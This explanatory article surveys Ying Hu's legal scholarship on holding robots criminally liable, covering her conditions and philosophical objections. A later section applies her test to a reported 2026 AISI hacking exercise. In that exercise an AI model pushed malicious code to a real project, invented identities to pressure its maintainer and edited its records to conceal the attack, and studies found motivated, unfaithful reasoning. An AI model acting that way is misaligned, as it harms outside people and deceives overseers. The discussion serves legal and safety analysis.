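# Ying Hu, legal scholar of robots and AI at the National University of Singapore

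## Ying Hu's career and the legal question of robot crime

Ying Hu is an assistant professor at the Faculty of Law of the National University of Singapore (NUS) who writes on technology, privacy and property. In her best-known article, *Robot Criminals* (2019), Hu argues that courts could rightly hold certain future robots criminally liable for harming people. In her view, convicting a robot would not replace the liability of its makers, trainers and owners. By 2019, legal scholars had been writing about robot crime for most of a decade. Some thought existing criminal law already applied to machines, while others thought no existing machine was a suitable target for it. Hu disagreed in part with both.

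### Education and posts

Hu was an undergraduate at Peking University in 2004–05, according to her January 2026 curriculum vitae at the National University of Singapore. She earned her first law degree (LLB) at the University of Hong Kong in 2009 and a master of laws (LLM) at Cambridge in 2010. In 2011 she completed the Postgraduate Certificate in Laws (PCLL) at the University of Hong Kong, the vocational course that Hong Kong law graduates take before training for practice. She trained at the international law firm Clifford Chance from 2011 to 2013 and qualified as a Hong Kong solicitor in 2013. In 2013–14 she was a judicial assistant at the Court of Final Appeal, Hong Kong's highest court, a job consisting largely of legal research for the judges, and lectured part-time at the University of Hong Kong.

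She first worked at NUS in 2014–15, as a research associate at the Centre for Banking & Finance Law, and published on equity crowdfunding and bank secrecy. Robots first appear in her record at Yale Law School, where she took a second LLM in 2016 and stayed for a year as a resident fellow of the Yale Information Society Project, a research centre on law and information technology. She returned to NUS from 2017 to 2019 as a Sheridan Fellow, a fixed-term post for early-career academics. Her CV shows no academic appointment between 2019 and 2023, though she became an academic fellow of the banking centre in 2020 and kept publishing. Yale awarded her the JSD, its research doctorate in law, in 2022. She became an assistant professor at NUS in 2023, and the university still listed her in that post in September 2026. Another university profile lists her working languages as English, Mandarin and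 Cantonese.

Hu lists her research interests as information privacy, law and technology, and property. She teaches global data privacy law, the principles of property law, and torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Criminal law is on neither list, although her most prominent article is about crime. She has devoted three publications to robot crime and four journal articles to personal data, and has also written on unjust enrichment and the liability of online platforms. Since 2023 she has been an academic fellow of the NUS Centre for Technology, Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & the Law. She reviews manuscripts for journals including the *Yale Law Journal* and the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, and in October 2025 she was an invited commentator at a Singapore event on AI in international dispute resolution.

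Her views on AI are in this scholarship. She appears to have given no interviews on AI risk and written no opinion pieces about it. The one newspaper article on her CV, for *Asia Times Online* in 2007, is about China's food safety laws.

### From a conference talk to a handbook chapter

We Robot is an annual conference, begun at the University of Miami in 2012, for people who build robots and people who shape the law and institutions around them. Hu spoke at the 2017 meeting, held at Yale Law School on 31 March and 1 April. Her talk was titled "Robot Criminals, Judges, and Lawyers", so it covered the justice system as a whole. Her later papers dealt only with robot criminals.

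The earliest of them, *Robot Criminal Liability Revisited* (Hu, 2018), is a chapter in a South Korean collection called *Dangerous Ideas in Law*. It starts with a robot doctor whose software weighs the pros and cons of every procedure. The robot deliberately withholds resuscitation from a dying patient, John, against his wishes and his family's. It has calculated that resuscitation would give him a 0.1% chance of living another week, in great pain, while his organs could save at least three other people. Hu asks whether the family has grounds to accuse the robot of criminal negligence, or even murder. Lawyers usually approach a new situation by comparing it with one they know, so she tries comparing the robot to a product, an animal, a corporation and a human.

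Hu's most lasting argument compares robots to corporations. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) quote her view that corporations are "structurally similar" to robots that use machine learning to choose a course of action. She infers that if there is reason to treat corporations as moral agents, beings that can do wrong and answer for it, there is reason to treat sophisticated robots the same way. Abbott and Sarch count her with Hallevy among the "expansionists" about punishing AI, and they note that *Robot Criminals* also relies heavily on the comparison with corporations.

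*Robot Criminals* appeared in the *University of Michigan Journal of Law Reform* in 2019. By then Hu had moved on from asking what a robot most resembles to asking what purposes a conviction would serve, chiefly publicly condemning a wrong and giving its victims some relief. She returned to the subject in *Robot Criminal Liability*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on human–robot interaction that went online on 7 December 2024. Her thesis had hardly changed. In both versions, a robot can be criminally liable only if it can make moral decisions, act on them and give its reasons, and the humans involved remain liable for their own part. The 2019 abstract ends with a call for a less human-centred account of moral agency, which the 2024 summary does not include.

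### What a crime requires

For most crimes, prosecutors must prove both an *actus reus* and a *mens rea*, though a small class of strict liability offences requires only the first. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a 2026 guide for practising lawyers, defines the *actus reus* as the physical act or omission that constitutes the offence, and the *mens rea* as the defendant's state of mind at the time, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Because an omission can be an *actus reus*, the robot doctor's failure to resuscitate John could count as one, but it is harder to establish that the robot had the required state of mind.

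In 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device and later pleaded guilty. If nobody had been in the driver's seat, and the engineers had tested the car properly and had no warning of the fault, the pedestrian would still have died, but nobody would have had a guilty state of mind. Lawyers call this a responsibility gap, in which a machine does serious harm and no human is sufficiently at fault to blame.

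The size of the gap depends on how much the law requires of the people behind the machine. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) examined this question, mostly under German law, in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* A programmer who knowingly makes a robot hurt someone is easy to hold responsible, because the robot is then only a tool. Negligence is harder, because an operator (their word for the producer, programmer or owner) might argue that a self-teaching machine acted on its own and that nobody could have predicted what it did. They reject this argument by comparing the operator to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out. The manager cannot escape blame by pointing out that tigers are wild, since the animal's unpredictability is the reason for keeping it in. German producers must therefore test a product before sale, watch for complaints afterwards, and warn customers or recall the product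 if it proves dangerous. If they don't, they can be guilty of causing bodily injury or even of homicide.

Taken strictly, though, the tiger argument would make operators responsible for everything a learning machine did, because they always know that it might do something unexpected. Because many robots are useful to society, Gless and colleagues would punish operators only for neglecting reasonable measures to control the risk. This limit seems sensible, but it means that no human is guilty if a robot kills someone after its operator has taken every reasonable measure. Weigend returned to this problem in his 2024 chapter *Forms of Robot Liability*, where he accepts that holding a human manufacturer or controller liable is an adequate answer as long as somebody can identify the person at fault.

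Criminal law already recognises one kind of non-human defendant, the corporation. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), a case about illegal rebates to favoured shippers, the US Supreme Court rejected the railroad's argument that it should not answer for the crimes of individual employees. The court reasoned that a corporation acts only through its agents, and held that prosecutors may charge it with crimes that employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Some American states set a stricter test for certain crimes and require conduct by a senior manager. Swiss law comes close to filling a responsibility gap by allowing a court to fine a company up to five million francs for a wrong committed in its business if the company was so badly organised that nobody can trace the wrong to a particular person.

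Germany has so far refused to hold companies criminally liable and imposes only administrative fines on them. Gless and colleagues report two German objections, that a company cannot set goals of its own and act on them, and that it cannot grasp that its conduct is wrong. Both objections also apply to robots. The corporate precedent helps Hu because it undermines the assumption that every defendant has a body and a mind, but it supports her case only in part. Every corporate crime involves people who acted, and Gless and colleagues observe that a fine on a company is really aimed at its shareholders and managers, who feel the loss, whereas a robot has no shareholders. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, describe a later chapter by Weigend as a study of extending corporate criminal responsibility to harm done by AI devices.

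### The two positions Hu answered

Gabriel Hallevy, a law professor at Ono Academic College in Israel, took the most permissive view. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) set out three models. Under "perpetration via another", a human uses the machine as an innocent instrument, and the human alone is guilty. The "natural probable consequence" model covers programmers or users who did not intend the offence but should have foreseen it as a likely result of their actions. Under direct liability, the radical model, the AI system itself is the defendant. Hallevy kept the same three models in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (2019).

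Hallevy argued that an AI system could be directly liable for a crime. He treated an offence as a list of external and mental requirements, and held that anything meeting all of them can be guilty, "human, corporate or AI entity". He saw "no substantive legal difference" between convicting a company and convicting an AI system. Whether a machine could be guilty then depends largely on how demanding the mental requirements are. Many machines know things if knowing only means taking in facts and processing them, but perhaps none do if it requires awareness.

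Hallevy was more guarded about this conclusion than his critics sometimes suggest. In the preface to *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), he allows that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on technological systems, at least for now. But he argues that lawmakers who dislike this "odd consequence" will have to change the basic definitions of criminal law to avoid it.

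Hu objects that meeting the elements of an offence is not a reason to punish. The elements are what a court must find before it may convict. They were written for human defendants, and nobody needed to ask why humans should be prosecuted. Prosecuting a robot does need a justification, which has to come from the purposes of criminal punishment. This is a good objection to the bare thesis of 2010. It is less damaging to Hallevy's 2015 book, which has a chapter on whether retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation make sense for AI systems. But even there the justification comes at the end, after liability, whereas Hu puts it first.

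Gless and colleagues took the opposite approach, asking what a being must be like before anyone can blame it. They chose German law as a hard test, reasoning that if robot liability could fit there, it could fit anywhere. They found that whether a robot can "act" depends on the definition. If an act is any movement that another agent has not conclusively determined, a self-driving car that decides not to stop at a junction may well be acting. A more demanding definition requires an actor to choose its own goals, which robots could not do in 2016.

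Blame was the greater obstacle. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1952 that adults may be blamed for breaking the law because they can choose between right and wrong, and the principle that punishment requires such blameworthiness has constitutional rank there. Gless and colleagues argued that a machine carrying out its programming has no such choice. They also considered a more sociological theory, popular with some German scholars, that a conviction restores the community's trust in a rule the offender has called into question. A robot would not be culpable under that theory either, because only someone who can take part in an argument about right and wrong can challenge a rule in the relevant sense. For the same reason, the law does not treat small children or the seriously mentally ill as culpable.

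Robots would also be hard to punish. A robot owns nothing, so its owner would pay the fine. Destroying a robot might look like an execution to a bystander, but it would mean nothing to the robot because it has no will to live.

Gless and colleagues said that this judgment applied to existing machines. Some researchers expected robots to learn moral reasoning, perhaps through a system of "merits" and "demerits" for their decisions. If that happened, Gless and colleagues wrote, culpability for robots would "no longer be out of the question", and one could blame a robot that could recognise its own action as undesirable.

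Hu starts from the possibility that Gless and colleagues left open. The robots she has in mind make nontrivial moral decisions, can communicate those decisions to humans, and may act without immediate human supervision. Gless and colleagues also required that a robot understand its punishment and connect it with the wrong it had done, an ability they thought was a long way off, but Hu's conditions do not include this.

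## Which robots could be criminals, and why Hu would convict them

In Hu's 2018 chapter, a robot doctor lets a patient, John, die because of its own weighing of costs and benefits, not because of a malfunction. Whom his family can accuse depends on which of Hu's four comparisons one accepts. If the robot is treated as a product, the family would look for a defect and pursue the manufacturer, but the software did what its designers built it to do, so the only defect is in its moral priorities. If the robot is more like an animal, the hospital may be to blame for failing to control it, although the robot, unlike an animal, withheld treatment for a reason. If it is compared to a human doctor, murder is an obvious charge, but the prosecutor would have to prove a guilty mind.

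The fourth comparison, with a corporation, does not require a human mind and is the one Hu kept in her later work. But it does not settle which robots qualify, and *Robot Criminals* sets out conditions they must meet.

### The three conditions

Under Hu's conditions, as Abbott and Sarch quote them, a robot must be "equipped with algorithms that can make nontrivial morally relevant decisions", "capable of communicating its moral decisions to humans" and "permitted to act on its environment without immediate human supervision". Hu calls a robot that meets all three a smart robot, and the software behind its moral choices its moral algorithms. Programmers may write those algorithms by hand, or the robot may learn its norms from robot trainers, people who shape those norms through teaching, feedback or data, in some cases without knowing that they are training anything.

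The requirement that a robot make moral decisions excludes most machines that hurt people. A factory arm that crushes a worker's hand made no decision about the worker, so there is no choice to condemn. The word "nontrivial" matters because many machines have built-in safety features. A lift door that reopens when it touches a passenger protects people, but few would call that a moral decision. The robot doctor clearly makes one when it chooses between a patient's wishes and other people's lives. A car that brakes for pedestrians is somewhere in between, and Hu's wording leaves the exact line unclear.

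Communication matters because a court needs to know whether a robot chose to let John die or its software crashed, and the two look the same from the outside. Abbott and Sarch mention programs that cannot give a reason for refusing a credit application. Such a program may do real harm, but nobody could tell whether it had made a moral decision or picked up a meaningless pattern in its data.

In her own summaries of *Robot Criminals* and of her 2024 chapter, *Robot Criminal Liability*, Hu goes further than this condition and requires the robot to give its reasons. Explaining a decision is much harder than announcing it. The robot doctor could announce "no resuscitation" with a single indicator light, but John's family would not learn why.

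The supervision condition separates a robot's decisions from those of the people around it. If a surgeon approves every movement of a surgical robot, the surgeon makes the decisions and the robot is an instrument. The condition also depends partly on humans, who must have "permitted" the robot to act alone, so a very capable system that can only offer advice would not qualify.

None of the conditions requires a smart robot to be conscious or to feel emotions such as guilt. This makes the test easier to apply, because a court can examine what a robot decided, what it told people and what its operators allowed it to do, while there is no accepted way to examine a machine for consciousness. It also means a robot could pass the test without the consciousness or emotion that many people think a wrongdoer must have.

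### A criminal code for robots

Hu proposes a separate criminal code for smart robots, which would set the minimum moral standards that society requires of them. A robot that fell below those standards would commit an offence. Hallevy, by contrast, would apply existing offences to any machine that met their elements. A separate code has a practical advantage, because existing offences define intent and recklessness with human minds in view, while legislators could base robot offences on things a court can check, such as which considerations a robot's moral algorithms took into account.

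Hu does not draft the code, so legislators would have to settle important questions, such as whether a robot doctor may ever override a patient's wishes and whether it should meet the standard of a competent human doctor or a higher one. There are reasons to set a higher standard for robots in some areas. Common-law countries generally do not oblige people to rescue strangers, partly because rescue can be dangerous and the duty would restrict their freedom, but both reasons are weaker for a robot. Hu also leaves the penalty fairly open, suggesting a range of measures that might make a convicted robot offend less in future.

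### What a conviction would achieve

Hu's first reason for convicting robots is censure. By convicting a robot, a court would declare publicly, in the community's name, that it was wrong to let John die. A civil court can order a manufacturer to compensate his family without declaring this. Such a statement may matter more for robots than for individual people, because thousands of machines can run the same software, and a bad moral rule could become common practice before anyone had debated it. But a regulator could also condemn the decision publicly without convicting anyone, so Hu's argument depends on a criminal verdict carrying a weight that other official statements lack.

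Hu argues that labelling the robot a criminal can ease victims' emotional harm. This assumes that people blame robots, and she draws on a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues, reported in *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* Forty undergraduates each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, and played a game for a $20 prize. Robovie then misjudged their performance and denied them the prize. In 50-minute interviews, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They blamed it less than they would have blamed a human, but more than a vending machine.

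The experiment supports Hu's assumption that people blame robots. Hu's claim that convicting a robot would make them feel better is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers measured blame but didn't punish Robovie to see whether the students' resentment faded. Losing $20 is also very different from losing a relative. After a death, people might blame a robot more, or they might blame the company that built it instead.

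Deterring the robot itself plays a smaller part in Hu's argument. The threat of punishment can change people's conduct because they already want to avoid the penalty. A robot takes a penalty into account only if its algorithms give it some weight, and a programmer who can add that weight can usually forbid the conduct directly. Hu therefore finds the case for deterring robots weak and looks to the effects on humans instead.

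One reason to prosecute a robot is that doing so might help to identify culpable people. To establish why the robot doctor let John die, investigators would have to examine its algorithms and training history, and they might find a programmer who ignored a warning or a trainer who taught it to undervalue dying patients. A police inquiry into the people alone could find the same evidence. Prosecuting the robot helps most when nobody yet has grounds to suspect a particular person, because it gives investigators a reason to start.

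The other effect is that the people who deal with a robot would police one another. Hu compares this with frankpledge, a medieval English system that bound men into small groups, usually of about ten, and made each group answer for its members. If a member committed a crime and the others failed to produce him, the whole group paid a fine, so members had a reason to watch one another. Owners and trainers who stood to lose a useful robot, or to see it publicly condemned, would likewise have a reason to watch how others treated and taught it. The comparison works best for a robot in one household or hospital ward, because members of a frankpledge group lived near each other and could notice trouble. It works less well for a robot that learns from thousands of strangers online, since those trainers cannot watch one another.

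### When no human is sufficiently at fault

Hu argues that there may be no culpable human when a robot causes harm, and considers manufacturers and trainers in turn. If a human were always culpable, convicting the robot would add little.

A manufacturer that has taken reasonable precautions commits no crime under the limit Gless and colleagues proposed. A robot that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so even a careful manufacturer may be unable to foresee a norm the robot later picks up from other people.

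Trainers may be even less to blame. Suppose the robot doctor learned its priorities from the records of a thousand human doctors. Each made defensible decisions about patients close to death, though a few gave slightly too much weight to the need for organs. None told the robot to ignore a patient's wishes, and most never knew it was learning from them. The robot combined their choices into a rule that no single doctor held. That rule is seriously wrong, but each doctor's contribution is too small or too innocent for a criminal conviction.

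Abbott and Sarch base an example on a real program, Random Darknet Shopper. This art project received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace, and bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, but later returned the program to its creators. Abbott and Sarch imagine a version that buys necessities for college dormitories, with code written by volunteers around the world. It learns from users' content that "necessities" can have a broader meaning and buys Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. It would be hard to say who counts as a developer, let alone which of them is guilty.

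This example supports Hu's claim that there may be no culpable human, but it also shows a limit of her solution. The imagined shopping program makes no moral decisions and cannot explain itself, so it fails her conditions, and neither the people nor the program would be criminally liable for its purchases. Hu's proposal would fill the responsibility gap only where the machine that caused the harm was a smart robot. Simpler learning machines can also cause serious harm without anyone being at fault, and under her proposal there would be no one to prosecute in those cases.

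Convicting a smart robot would not excuse its manufacturers, trainers or owners. In principle, this answers the worry that companies would use robots as scapegoats, but a prosecutor with limited time might still settle for convicting the robot. Hu hopes that robot trials will lead investigators to guilty humans, but that depends on prosecutors continuing to look for them.

### Applying the conditions to AI in 2026

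Hu's 2019 argument concerned a type of robot that she thought "likely to emerge in the future". Some AI agents of 2026 come close enough to her conditions to be worth testing against them, although this application of her test is not her own. A useful case appears in the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI reported that it ran hacking exercises 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. Each model had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, on a simulated network. In ten runs, agents also took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic reported unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

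In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. A person who did the same could face prosecution for the attempt.

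Mythos 5 has no body, but Hu's wording requires action on an environment and does not mention a body. The agent worked alone over many steps, with internet access that AISI had deliberately left on. AISI had not permitted the attack, but it had permitted the agent to act without immediate supervision, which meets that condition.

The incident also resembles cases where Hu expects no human to be sufficiently culpable. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had no live monitoring designed for the exercise. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs with sound instructions. Nobody told it to deceive anyone. AISI identified these failings itself without any proceedings against the model, so at least in this case the investigators did not need a robot defendant. But AISI investigated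 voluntarily, and a company facing prosecution might not.

It is harder to establish that the model made moral decisions. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) examines how far the model's failure to respect its limits contributed to the attack. The accompanying technical study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examines several models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In simulated replays of the incident, the share of attacking runs that contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57% across the models. The models therefore often attacked without considering harm, and sometimes considered it and attacked anyway.

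In a larger test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, another Anthropic model. When Opus 5 held back, its stated reasons were mostly that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as a captcha that kept it from opening an account in one run. Refusing to attack because it would harm a stranger looks like a nontrivial moral decision, while giving up because of a captcha does not. Hu requires only that a robot *can* make such decisions, so Opus 5 more plausibly meets this condition, even though Mythos 5 did more that a court might want to condemn. The comparison is imperfect because newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason.

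Communication is the most doubtful condition. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues started from the point in the incident where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added evidence to its summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. With about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

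Mythos 5 could still communicate moral judgements, since it gave the right ones when asked. People also do things they know to be wrong, and a thief's admission that stealing is wrong supports convicting him. But the thief who admits this is the same person who stole, whereas in the experiment the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same run. The question itself may have prompted a judgement that the attacking model never made, so the model may not have communicated the decision it acted on.

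The model's explanations were less reliable still. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" but acknowledge that their evidence about its cause in training is indirect. A court that relied on the model's account would have heard that no real person was involved.

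Other research is mixed on whether models' stated reasons match what drives their answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports tests of whether individual reasoning steps affected the answers of 16 models. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that also found reasoning models substantially more faithful than others, though in a narrow test that used hints inviting the model to agree with the user.

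Other failures look more like the AISI case. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model had to stay faithful to source documents even when they conflicted with its training. In 65% of its reasoning traces on such documents, it argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. A reader would see an explanation that looked responsible, but would not learn that the model had abandoned its task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations by changing details of a prompt and checking whether the answer changed. It found cases where the written reasoning left out important parts of the decision.

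Under Hu's looser wording, a model like Opus 5 may already qualify as a smart robot, since it makes some moral decisions, can state them and works unsupervised. Her stricter wording would also require a prosecutor to show that the reasons the model gave were the ones that led to its decisions. Researchers can test this far more easily on a short maths problem than on a long hacking task.

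## Whether a robot can do wrong and be punished

A robot could meet all of Hu's conditions and still be unsuitable for conviction. To convict a defendant is to declare that it did wrong, and many lawyers and philosophers doubt that a machine can do wrong, even one that can explain its actions well. Hu considers four such objections: that a robot cannot act intentionally, that it cannot know an act is wrong, that its desires are not its own, and that it cannot be punished.

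Hu argues that a smart robot can be morally responsible, which is harder to defend than the position of some of her allies. Abbott and Sarch, for example, defend only legal culpability, which lawmakers can define to suit the purposes of the law.

### Acting intentionally

Criminal law punishes people for their actions, and a sneeze or a fall down the stairs is not an action. According to the philosopher Donald Davidson, an event is somebody's action only if it is intentional under at least one description. A man who flips a switch to light a room may also alert a burglar outside without meaning to. Alerting the burglar is still something he did, because he flipped the switch intentionally. On this account, if robots have no intentions, they perform no actions and so commit no crimes.

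John Searle's Chinese room argument supports the claim that robots have no intentions. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. He matches the characters by shape and sends out the replies the book prescribes. People outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he understands nothing. A computer also handles symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. If Searle is right, the robot doctor would have no intention of letting its patient John die, because its symbols would mean nothing to it.

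Hu replies that people already accept that corporations can act intentionally without a human mind. She follows the philosopher Peter French, who argued in 1979 that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart that settles who decides what and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. French's example was Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. The executives who voted for it may have had private motives, but the company joined for corporate reasons if the vote followed its procedures and fitted its policies. Hu calls a robot's moral algorithms "functionally similar" to such a structure, in a passage that Abbott and Sarch quote. On this view, a robot that acts under its moral algorithms acts for its own reasons, and therefore intentionally.

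In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that the comparison with corporations fails because corporations consist of people and act only through them. They criticise several writers who use the comparison, including Hallevy. They do not quote Hu, but her argument has the same form.

Their case against it covers two situations. If the employees behind a corporate wrong are to blame, the company has an excuse, because it could only do what its members made it do. They compare the company to a person whose brain is controlled by an evil neuroscientist. If no employee is to blame, it doesn't follow that the company is. They imagine a Mafia boss who plans to kill a rival at a wedding. Before he can, his toddler picks up a loaded gun, mistakes it for a toy and shoots the rival dead. The boss wanted this death, but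 he is not guilty of murder, because his plan did not cause it. Likewise, a company can have a bad policy and its staff can cause harm without the policy having caused that harm.

Neither problem arises for robots, because a robot does not act through people. Bhargava and Velasquez accept this and conclude that anyone who believes in robot responsibility should argue for it directly. But Hu would then lose her answer to Searle. Gulf Oil's executives knew what uranium was, so somebody inside the company understood the decision. There may be nobody inside a robot who understands anything, and French's theory cannot make up for that.

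Abbott and Sarch suggest a test of intention that does not rely on the corporation. They take it from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that people who intend an outcome adjust their actions to bring it about. A driver who means to hit a pedestrian will swerve to follow if the pedestrian moves, while a driver who merely foresees a collision will not. A court could ask whether a self-driving car was looking for ways to make the collision more likely and changing course accordingly. The court could answer that question, though the expert evidence might be very expensive.

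By this test, the AI model Mythos 5 probably did intend to get its malicious code accepted during the AISI exercise. It invented people to pressure the maintainer and covered its tracks when someone objected. Searle would say that this is only behaviour, but juries also infer a human defendant's intentions largely from behaviour, so the test relies on much the same evidence as courts already use.

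### Knowing that an act is wrong

A tiger that stalks and kills a tourist intends the kill by Bratman's test, but it does nothing morally wrong because it cannot know that killing people is wrong. Only a being with that ability can be a wrongdoer, so if a robot also lacks it, the robot is not a murderer either. Criminal law applies a similar principle to people. Under the M'Naghten rules, which English judges laid down in 1843, defendants are legally insane if a disease of the mind kept them from knowing what they were doing or that it was wrong.

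Smart robots differ from the tiger in having moral algorithms, which Hu defines as algorithms that choose between courses of action that ordinary members of society might consider right or wrong. These algorithms may apply strict rules, follow looser principles, or weigh the interests at stake and pick the option with the highest expected value. Unlike a tiger, the robot doctor could treat John's wishes as a reason to resuscitate him, give them too little weight, and report this afterwards.

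This shows that a robot can sort actions much as people do. Whether it knows that some are wrong depends on what counts as knowing. A traveller can learn which gestures the locals find obscene without seeing anything bad in them. If the law requires only this kind of knowledge, a smart robot has it. If a wrongdoer must also understand why a patient's death matters, a robot that cares about nothing may not qualify, but neither would some human offenders whom courts convict. Hu's call for a less human-centred account of moral agency is most useful here, because it would let her accept the less demanding kind of knowledge.

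The American Model Penal Code excuses defendants whose mental defect left them unable either to appreciate that their conduct was criminal or to make it conform to the law. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 went on attacking in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful. A robot like that might know an act was wrong and still have a defence, if its training had left it unable to act on that knowledge. This is a further difficulty for Hu's three conditions, none of which requires a robot to be able to follow its own moral judgement.

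Abbott and Sarch avoid the question of moral knowledge by focusing on conduct. They write that, on the prevailing theory, people are criminally culpable to the extent that their actions show insufficient regard for interests the law protects, and their private feelings matter much less. A company shows insufficient regard for a town if it learns that its waste is seeping into the town's drinking water and carries on as before. An AI system could also show insufficient regard if its programmers had enabled it to take account of human interests and legal requirements, and it then acted as though they mattered little.

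They compare this idea with Hu's moral algorithms but present it as a purely legal standard. It would make robots easier to convict than Hu's theory does, but it would serve her purposes less well. She wants the verdict to condemn a moral wrong, and a finding of legal culpability alone would not establish one.

### Where a robot's desires come from

The third objection is that people are responsible for what they do because they act on their own desires, while a robot's desires all come from its manufacturers and trainers. On this view, responsibility for the robot's conduct belongs to them or to nobody.

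Hu's reply draws on Christian List and Philip Pettit, who ask in *Group Agency* (2011) how a group can have views of its own when everything that goes into those views comes from its members. They illustrate this with a vote. Suppose a hospital committee of three doctors must decide whether to withhold treatment, and its rules allow this only if the patient cannot recover (P) and treatment would cause severe pain (Q). The committee votes on P and Q separately and draws its conclusion from the results. The table shows two committees.

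| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A:** first doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| second doctor | yes | no | no |
| third doctor | no | yes | no |
| *Group A's decision* | *yes* | *yes* | *yes* |
| **Group B:** first doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| second doctor | no | no | no |
| third doctor | no | no | no |
| *Group B's decision* | *no* | *no* | *no* |

In each group, one doctor would withhold treatment and two would not. Yet group A withholds it, because most of its members accept P and most accept Q, while group B continues treatment. Someone who knew only what each doctor thought about "P and Q" could not tell what either group would decide. So a group's judgement on a question can differ from what most of its members think about it. The group's judgement still depends entirely on the members, since anyone who knew their votes on P and Q and the voting procedure could work out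 the result.

Part of this applies to robots too. If the robot doctor learned from the doctors in group A and followed the majority on each point, it would let a patient die whom two of its three trainers would have treated. The robot would not merely have done what its trainers wanted. This supports Hu's claim that a robot can do something seriously wrong without any trainer being much to blame. But a spreadsheet could count the same votes and reach the same decision, and nobody thinks a spreadsheet is a moral agent. The example shows that the robot's decision can differ from what most of its trainers would have decided, but it leaves open whether the robot can be morally responsible for that decision.

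List and Pettit require more than this to hold a group responsible. The group must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. A smart robot faces such choices by definition, and its ability to communicate them is some evidence of judgement. Control is harder to show. The members of a committee can notice that their procedure gives terrible results and change it.

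Bhargava and Velasquez use an example to show that an AI system is more independent of its maker than a company is of its members. A racist programmer writes software that approves mortgages. He later gives up his racist beliefs, but the software continues to discriminate. If every member of a racist group gave up those beliefs, the group would change too. An AI system is also less able than a company to reform, unless it can revise what its maker put into it. A smart robot that keeps learning might be able to do this, but Hu's conditions do not require a robot to keep learning.

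*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) also begins with an analogy between robots and human groups, but its conclusion is less favourable to Hu. It applies the philosopher Alfred Mele's theory that responsibility depends partly on how someone came by their values. If captors brainwash a woman overnight, she does not bear the same responsibility for acting on her new values as she would if she had formed them herself, even if she now reasons as well as anyone. The article argues that a robot's history would likewise deprive it of autonomy, even if it had every capacity that moral agency requires.

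Hu can answer that children do not choose their upbringing either, but children have years to question it before the law holds them fully responsible. If that difference is what matters, it would be fairer to prosecute a robot that had revised its norms over a long working life than a new one, yet Hu's conditions treat the two alike.

In *Guilty Robots?*, Simmler and Markwalder (2018) think it is a mistake to search for a true inner source of freedom, in humans as well as robots. Nobody can prove scientifically that a human defendant could have acted otherwise. Courts convict anyway because people treat one another as free, and this practice makes freedom real in law. Being a person in criminal law is also a social status, held by those whom others expect to follow norms and who can disappoint that expectation. Most Western legal systems already give this status to companies. Robots could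 have it too if they came to do highly complex things and people began to see them as acting freely.

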